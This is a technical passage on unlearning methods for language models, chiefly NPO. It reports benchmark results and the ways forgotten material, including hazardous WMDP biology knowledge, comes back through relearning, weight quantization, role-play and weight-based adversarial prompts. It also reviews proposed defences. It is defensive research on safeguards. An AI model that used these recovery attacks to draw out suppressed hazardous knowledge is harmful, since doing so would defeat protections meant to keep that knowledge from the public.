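Two other benchmarks use less artificial material than TOFU. MUSE tests whether a model can forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. It gives separate scores, from 0 to 100, for how well the model reproduces the text and how well it answers questions about the content. It also provides a retrained model for comparison. Fan and colleagues tested NPO on the news task with a Llama-2-7B model trained on BBC articles.

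| Model | Reproducing forgotten text | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles | Privacy leakage (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | −98.7 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 0 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 108.9 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 72.9 |

On MUSE, NPO almost completely stopped the model from reproducing the articles, leaving it far less able to do so than the retrained model. But it closed only a fifth of the gap to the retrained model in knowledge of their content. The difference may come from the training data, because MUSE's forget set is the text of the articles, while its knowledge test consists of questions about them. TOFU uses the same questions for training and testing, so NPO's success there may be weak evidence that it removes facts a model can express in other words.

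The privacy score comes from a membership inference attack, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether it was trained on a given text. The original model was unusually confident on the articles to be forgotten. NPO's score is about as far from zero in the opposite direction, so an attacker could identify those articles by the low probability the model now assigns them. SimNPO came closer than NPO to the retrained model on three of the four measures. The comparison somewhat favours SimNPO, because Fan and colleagues tuned it for this task but ran NPO with the benchmark's existing settings.

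WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Researchers test unlearning on ordinary chat models that learned this material during their original training, so there is no model retrained without it to match. Unlearning succeeds if the model does poorly on these questions but still answers others well.

The method introduced with WMDP is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). NPO lowers the probability of particular answers, whereas RMU changes the activations inside the model, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In the form that Dorna and colleagues give, and leaving out the averaging over tokens, its loss is

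$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|\phi_\theta(s)-c\,u\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|\phi_\theta(s)-\phi_{\text{ref}}(s)\big\|^2$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a layer's activations on text $s$, $u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards the random vector, which leaves later layers with little to work with. The second keeps the activations on other text as they were.

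Fan and colleagues compared the methods on the biology questions, using the chat model Zephyr-7B. RMU reduced accuracy from 65% to 32%, while NPO and SimNPO both reduced it to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 59% to 57% with RMU, but to 48% with SimNPO and 44% with NPO. The researchers attribute RMU's smaller loss to its changing only three layers, while the other two methods changed the whole model. NPO's extra six points of forgetting do not justify losing 13 more points of general knowledge, especially since a model that had never seen the hazardous texts might still beat guessing by using ordinary biology.

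### Ranking the methods and testing the metrics

Papers test unlearning methods under different settings, so it is hard to tell whether a method is better or just better tuned. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods in their OpenUnlearning framework, giving each 27 tuning trials on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B. They took the harmonic mean of each method's scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained model under four membership inference attacks.

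SimNPO came first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52. NPO scored 0.15, tied with two other methods. It kept nearly all of the model's utility (0.99) but forgot too much, as it had on MUSE. Its forgetting score was 0.52, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model, and its privacy score was only 0.06.

The order changes completely without the privacy score. NPO rises to 0.69, SimNPO falls to 0.49, and gradient ascent with a retain loss moves from last place to first with 0.87. This second ranking is a poor guide to unlearning because a model can score higher on it by forgetting more than the retrained model does, and NPO ranks above the retrained model.

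The tuning procedure has the same bias. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only forgetting and utility scores, since a developer would not have the retrained model that the privacy scores require. This favours settings that forget too much, which the final ranking then penalises. They warn that different ranking schemes give very different results, and that the field has no agreed rule for which measures to use in tuning and which to save for the final comparison.

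They also tested 12 of the metrics. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts in various forms and 30 on similar material without those facts, then checked how well each metric separated the two groups. A version of the Truth Ratio did best, scoring 0.95 out of 1, while ROUGE scored 0.79. A second test checked whether a metric's result held after changes to the model, such as storing its weights at lower precision or briefly training it on the forget set again. Extraction strength had the best overall score. These results give some support for using the Truth Ratio as a sign of knowledge, but the 12 metrics did not include the p-value that TOFU calculates from it.

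The four membership inference attacks separated the two groups of models well, with scores between 0.81 and 0.93, but they were the least robust of the 12 metrics. NPO's low place in the main ranking depends on these attacks. In the 2026 comparison by Gupta and colleagues, which used the same framework with a 3-billion-parameter model, NPO's privacy leakage on the 10% task was 7.9, fairly close to the ideal of zero. The two papers measure privacy differently, but the contrast suggests that whether NPO overshoots depends on the model and settings.

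NPO and its relatives had similar forget quality in that comparison. SimNPO scored between 0.92 and 1.00 across the three tasks, while RMU scored between 0.47 and 0.77. Two prompt-based methods that leave the weights unchanged scored below 0.01 on the 10% task. NPO's utility was close to 0.49 throughout, similar to that of the other methods that change the weights. These results are for plainly worded questions, and the same paper's results on adversarial prompts were much less favourable.

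### NPO as a baseline and a parent

NPO soon became the main method that researchers tried to improve on. Wang and colleagues described it as the recognised state of the art, and Fan and colleagues used it as their main baseline. Researchers have also derived other methods from it, including SimNPO, TNPO and a version for machine-learning models that work on graphs.

Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO) restores the preferred answers that NPO had removed from DPO. The model first generates plausible alternatives to each answer in the forget set. Training then raises the probability of these alternatives and lowers that of the true answer. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, AltPO had the highest forget quality on the 5% and 10% tasks, at 0.99 on both, but its lead over NPO was small. Two of Gupta's co-authors, Abhishek Lalwani and Sadid Hasan, also helped develop AltPO. In the ranking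 by Dorna and colleagues, AltPO and NPO had the same poor privacy score of 0.06.

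## What attempts to recover the forgotten material show

When an unlearned model answers a direct question wrongly, it may have lost the fact, or its weights may still encode the fact without the model using it to answer. A low score on direct questions and a low NPO loss can both occur in either case.

Researchers have tried to recover the material to test whether it was removed or only suppressed. They train the unlearned model a little further, store its weights less precisely, change the questions, or look for the facts in its internal activations. The results of further training are hard to interpret on their own, because any capable model can learn from new examples. A fair test gives the same extra training to a model retrained without the material. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it still held some of the material. Where no retrained model exists, researchers can train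 the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that don't follow from them.

### Relearning

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on examples from the forget set. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 51% after three passes of relearning, and to 63% when they used 60 examples, close to the original model's 65%. (The paper reports these results as unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus accuracy.) They had no retrained model to compare with, but 60 examples are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the questions, so much of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the model after unlearning.

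Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a stricter test in 2024. The experimenter makes a model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on 80% of them, and tests it on the other 20%. The facts are split so that those used for retraining reveal as little as possible about those used for testing. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to NPO with Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

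| Forgotten material | Original model | After NPO | Held-out facts after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 23.9 | 57.1 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4 | 27.9 | 63.4 |

The model recovered almost all the forgotten material, including facts that the relearning data did not contain. The held-out groups have only about 29 questions for biology and 41 for cybersecurity, and the researchers report the best smoothed score from a run of up to 100 passes. These factors could add a few points, but not 33 to 41. The extra training may have only repaired the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but even then the correct answers must have survived NPO.

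In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. For comparison, they trained another on the web text alone (the retrained model). After unlearning the books, they fine-tuned on one part of the text and measured prediction loss on another. Fine-tuning reversed NPO within 10 steps, whereas the retrained model had to learn the books for the first time. This result is weaker evidence about facts than the held-out test, because NPO lowers the probability of whole passages, and some of the quick recovery may therefore be in grammar and style.

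In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) made the same comparison on TOFU's 10% task, using models from eight unlearning methods, including NPO and SimNPO. They trained each unlearned model and the retrained model on the forget set for one pass. If a score rises $k$ times as much in the unlearned model as in the retrained one, their stability measure equals $2/(k+1)$, so equal gains give 1. The measure averaged 0.20 for ROUGE, the word-overlap score. For a single model, 0.20 would mean that ROUGE rose about nine times as much as in the retrained model. The researchers don't report this figure separately for NPO.

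SimNPO seems more resistant to relearning than NPO. When Fan and colleagues tested both on TOFU, SimNPO's forget quality declined more slowly.

NPO's adaptive weight does not protect against any of this, because it scales only NPO's updates. Relearning uses the ordinary prediction loss, which pushes up the correct token's raw output score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. The push is therefore strongest on the tokens that NPO has made improbable.

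Xiao and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on the directions in which a model's activations vary most across the forget set. They found that unlearning mainly changes the activations along a few of these dominant directions, and that relearning mostly undoes those changes. With gradient ascent, it often reversed more than 90% of the change there, and NPO showed the same pattern. Their simplified theory puts the share recovered along direction $k$ after $T$ relearning steps at

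$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant direction has recovered 99% of its change, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered about 4.5%. The derivation treats the network as nearly linear and assumes that the relearning data vary along the same main directions as the forget set. It therefore explains why related data are so effective, but says little about unrelated data.

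### Storing the weights less precisely

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, such as 16 for 4-bit storage. If unlearning has changed a weight only slightly, the old and new values can round to the same number, which cancels the change. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, who did not develop NPO, showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that this can bring back information a model had seemed to forget. Quantization adds no new data, so the recovered information must have been in the weights. Methods that make small changes to preserve the model's other abilities are the most vulnerable to this.

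The effect does not always appear. Lee and colleagues compressed their unlearned TOFU models to 4 bits and found most scores nearly unchanged. On a stability scale where 1 means no change, the Truth Ratio averaged 0.996 and extraction strength averaged 0.970, the value a score would get if it rose by about 6%. Answers often overlapped less with the reference after compression, which suggests that rounding the weights damaged the writing more than it restored the forgotten facts. The averages cover all eight methods but include only models that had kept at least 80% of their utility and passed as unlearned. The findings may differ because of how far unlearning moved the weights, which depends heavily on the learning rate.

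### Rephrased and adversarial questions

Prompts don't change a model's weights, so a prompt that draws out a forgotten fact without containing it is direct evidence that the fact was suppressed rather than erased. Gupta and colleagues tested the models that had scored well on TOFU's 1% task. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and rewrote the ones that failed. A judge model rated how much of the reference answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.2 counted as successes. The success rate was 72.8% for NPO and 74.7% for SimNPO, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

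These rates probably overstate the leakage. The study has no retrained model for comparison, and the judge can count a fluent wrong guess as a success, even though a retrained model would guess that way too. One response from a SimNPO model listed an invented author's parents as an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the judge still scored the response 0.74. A human reader agreed with the judge's verdict in seven of ten cases. Rewriting the failed prompts also gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

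Some of the leakage is certainly real. An NPO model reproduced verbatim a 27-word answer about how the parents of Nikolai Abilov, another invented author, had influenced his writing, and no model could do that by guessing. Elaborate prompts may not be necessary, since questions that only asked for a full factual answer from the training data succeeded 77.5% of the time with NPO, more often than role-play.

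Translating the questions into seven other languages had much less effect. Across four unlearning methods, only 2.95% of answers overlapped with the reference enough to count as leaks. For both NPO and SimNPO, the rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. However, word overlap is a poor measure across languages, because a correct answer in Arabic shares few words with an English reference.

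*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which can be scored without a judge. It compared attacks that use only conversation with one that uses the model's weights to search for text to put before the question. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions, with the better of two conversational attacks.

| Model and method | Before unlearning | Direct questions | Conversational attack | Attack using the weights |
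|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 69.1 | 29.5 | 25.3 | 54.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 69.1 | 26.1 | 24.7 | 60.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 65.9 | 25.3 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 65.9 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 41.4 |

With access to the weights, the researchers recovered more than half of what NPO had appeared to remove from each model. The same attack raised the score of RMU, the method that scrambles activations, only from 25% to 28% on Llama-3-8B, so the attack does not automatically produce correct answers. SimNPO did worse than NPO on Llama-3-8B. On Zephyr-7B, SimNPO had removed much less to begin with, and no attack recovered more than direct questions did. Recovery was smaller in cybersecurity, where the original models had less knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, which had scored 44.4% before unlearning, the best attack raised NPO's score from 36.2% to 41.7% and SimNPO's from 27.6% to 38.7%.

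The conversational attacks recovered almost nothing from NPO in biology, which matters in practice because people who use a model through a company's website cannot access its weights. But this failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. On Llama-3-8B, SimNPO scored 24.67% under both conversational attacks, and again when the researchers put worked examples of three kinds before the question. A model that picked the same letter every time would produce a constant score. These models may have lost the ability to choose an answer in biology but kept the knowledge needed to choose well.

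The damage to related knowledge fits that reading. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 harmless expert questions on closely related biology. NPO reduced accuracy on them from 100% to 36% on Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 26% on Zephyr-7B, where guessing would give 25%. SimNPO left the two models at 29% and 67%, respectively. NPO thus left both models close to guessing on harmless biology, while much of the hazardous material remained recoverable.

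### Looking inside the model

Lee and colleagues measured what remains in the activations by moving them from one model to another. They ran the original TOFU model, which knows the forgotten authors, and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the retrained model. If that layer normally carries the fact, the probability of the correct answer drops. They then repeated the swap with the unlearned model's activations. If unlearning has removed the fact, the drop should be just as large. If the fact is still there, the original model's later layers can read it and the probability hardly changes. The score for layer $l$ is

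$$\min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{retrained}}}\right)\right)$$

where $\Delta_l$ is the average drop in log-probability over the words that state the fact. The overall score averages over the layers that carry the fact, giving more weight to those that carry more of it. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that it has gone as completely as in the retrained model.

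The researchers checked the scale on models with a known history. A model that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.496. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget-set facts from models trained without them. NPO scored 0.619 and SimNPO 0.739, so both fell short of the cut-off. The gap between them is based on one configuration of each method, which the researchers had chosen using other measures.

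NPO did better when the researchers included the new score in choosing its settings. They picked a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and NPO's score rose by 0.199 to about 0.82, above the cut-off. This is the strongest evidence that NPO can remove facts as well as hide them, and it suggests that some of NPO's poor results reflect cautious training. But it comes from a model with a billion parameters that learned the facts in a short fine-tuning run. The score is also capped at 1, so a model with badly distorted activations can score the same as one that has lost the facts, although the researchers did count general ability when choosing the settings.

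### Repairs

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the best-known attempt to make NPO's effect last. Chongyu Fan, Jinghan Jia and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025). Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ where the unlearning loss is low. SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the worst small change $\epsilon$:

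$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta+\epsilon)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss. Finding the worst change exactly would take too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the unlearning loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. For a single forgotten answer, that step points the same way as a relearning step, since both make the answer more likely, so each update trains the model against a small relearning attack.

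SAM did little for NPO in the held-out test. Accuracy after relearning was 57.7% with SAM and 57.1% without it for cybersecurity, 61.9% and 66.7% for biology, and 62.9% and 63.4% for dates. The drop in biology amounts to one or two questions. A long attack like this one tests whether the knowledge survives at all, so SAM could still slow a shorter attack.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, directly targets the speed of relearning. One part flattens the prediction loss on the forget set around the released weights, so that a relearning step lowers it only a little. The other gives the loss much higher curvature in some directions than in others. Relearning then requires small steps to stay stable in the high-curvature directions, which slows progress in the flatter ones. After three passes of relearning, unlearning effectiveness was 0.74 for NPO with BECON and 0.49 for NPO alone. With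 60 examples, the scores were 0.64 and 0.37.

BECON's developers acknowledge that it delays recovery but does not prevent it. The supporting theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent, and neither assumption holds for ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. In a separate experiment, they tried to keep Llama-2-7B from learning harmful behaviour by using BECON. The rate of harmful responses was 1% after five passes of hostile training, 27% after 20 passes and 50% after 50. A test with three passes and 60 examples is mild by comparison.

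Based on their account of dominant directions, Xiao and colleagues propose a repair that removes those directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. This pushes the changes into directions that relearning restores slowly. They applied it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a related method that also acts on activations, but not to NPO. With MLP Breaking on the biology questions, the repair alone lowered accuracy after relearning only from 58.8% to 57.5%. An earlier technique by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, which filters the main directions out of the gradients, lowered it to 29.7%, and combining the two lowered it to 26.4%, close to guessing. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy was lower when the earlier technique was combined with SAM (28.5%) than with the new repair (31.6%). Most of the gain therefore came from filtering the gradients, and these experiments don't show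 that this would help NPO.

Ghosal and colleagues avoid the problem by preparing for deletion during the original training. Some neurons in their model are active for every document, and each source of text also gets a fixed random selection from a large pool of others. Details found in only one source tend to be stored in that source's neurons, because updates from other documents disturb them less there. To make the model forget a source, a developer switches off that source's neurons. With the Harry Potter neurons off, the model relearned the books about as fast as the retrained model did, and a search for prompts that would draw out the text worked no better on it. However, the developer has to decide before training what counts as a source, and the largest model tested had a billion parameters. The method also can't remove anything from an ordinary model that has already finished training,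 which is the case NPO was designed for.
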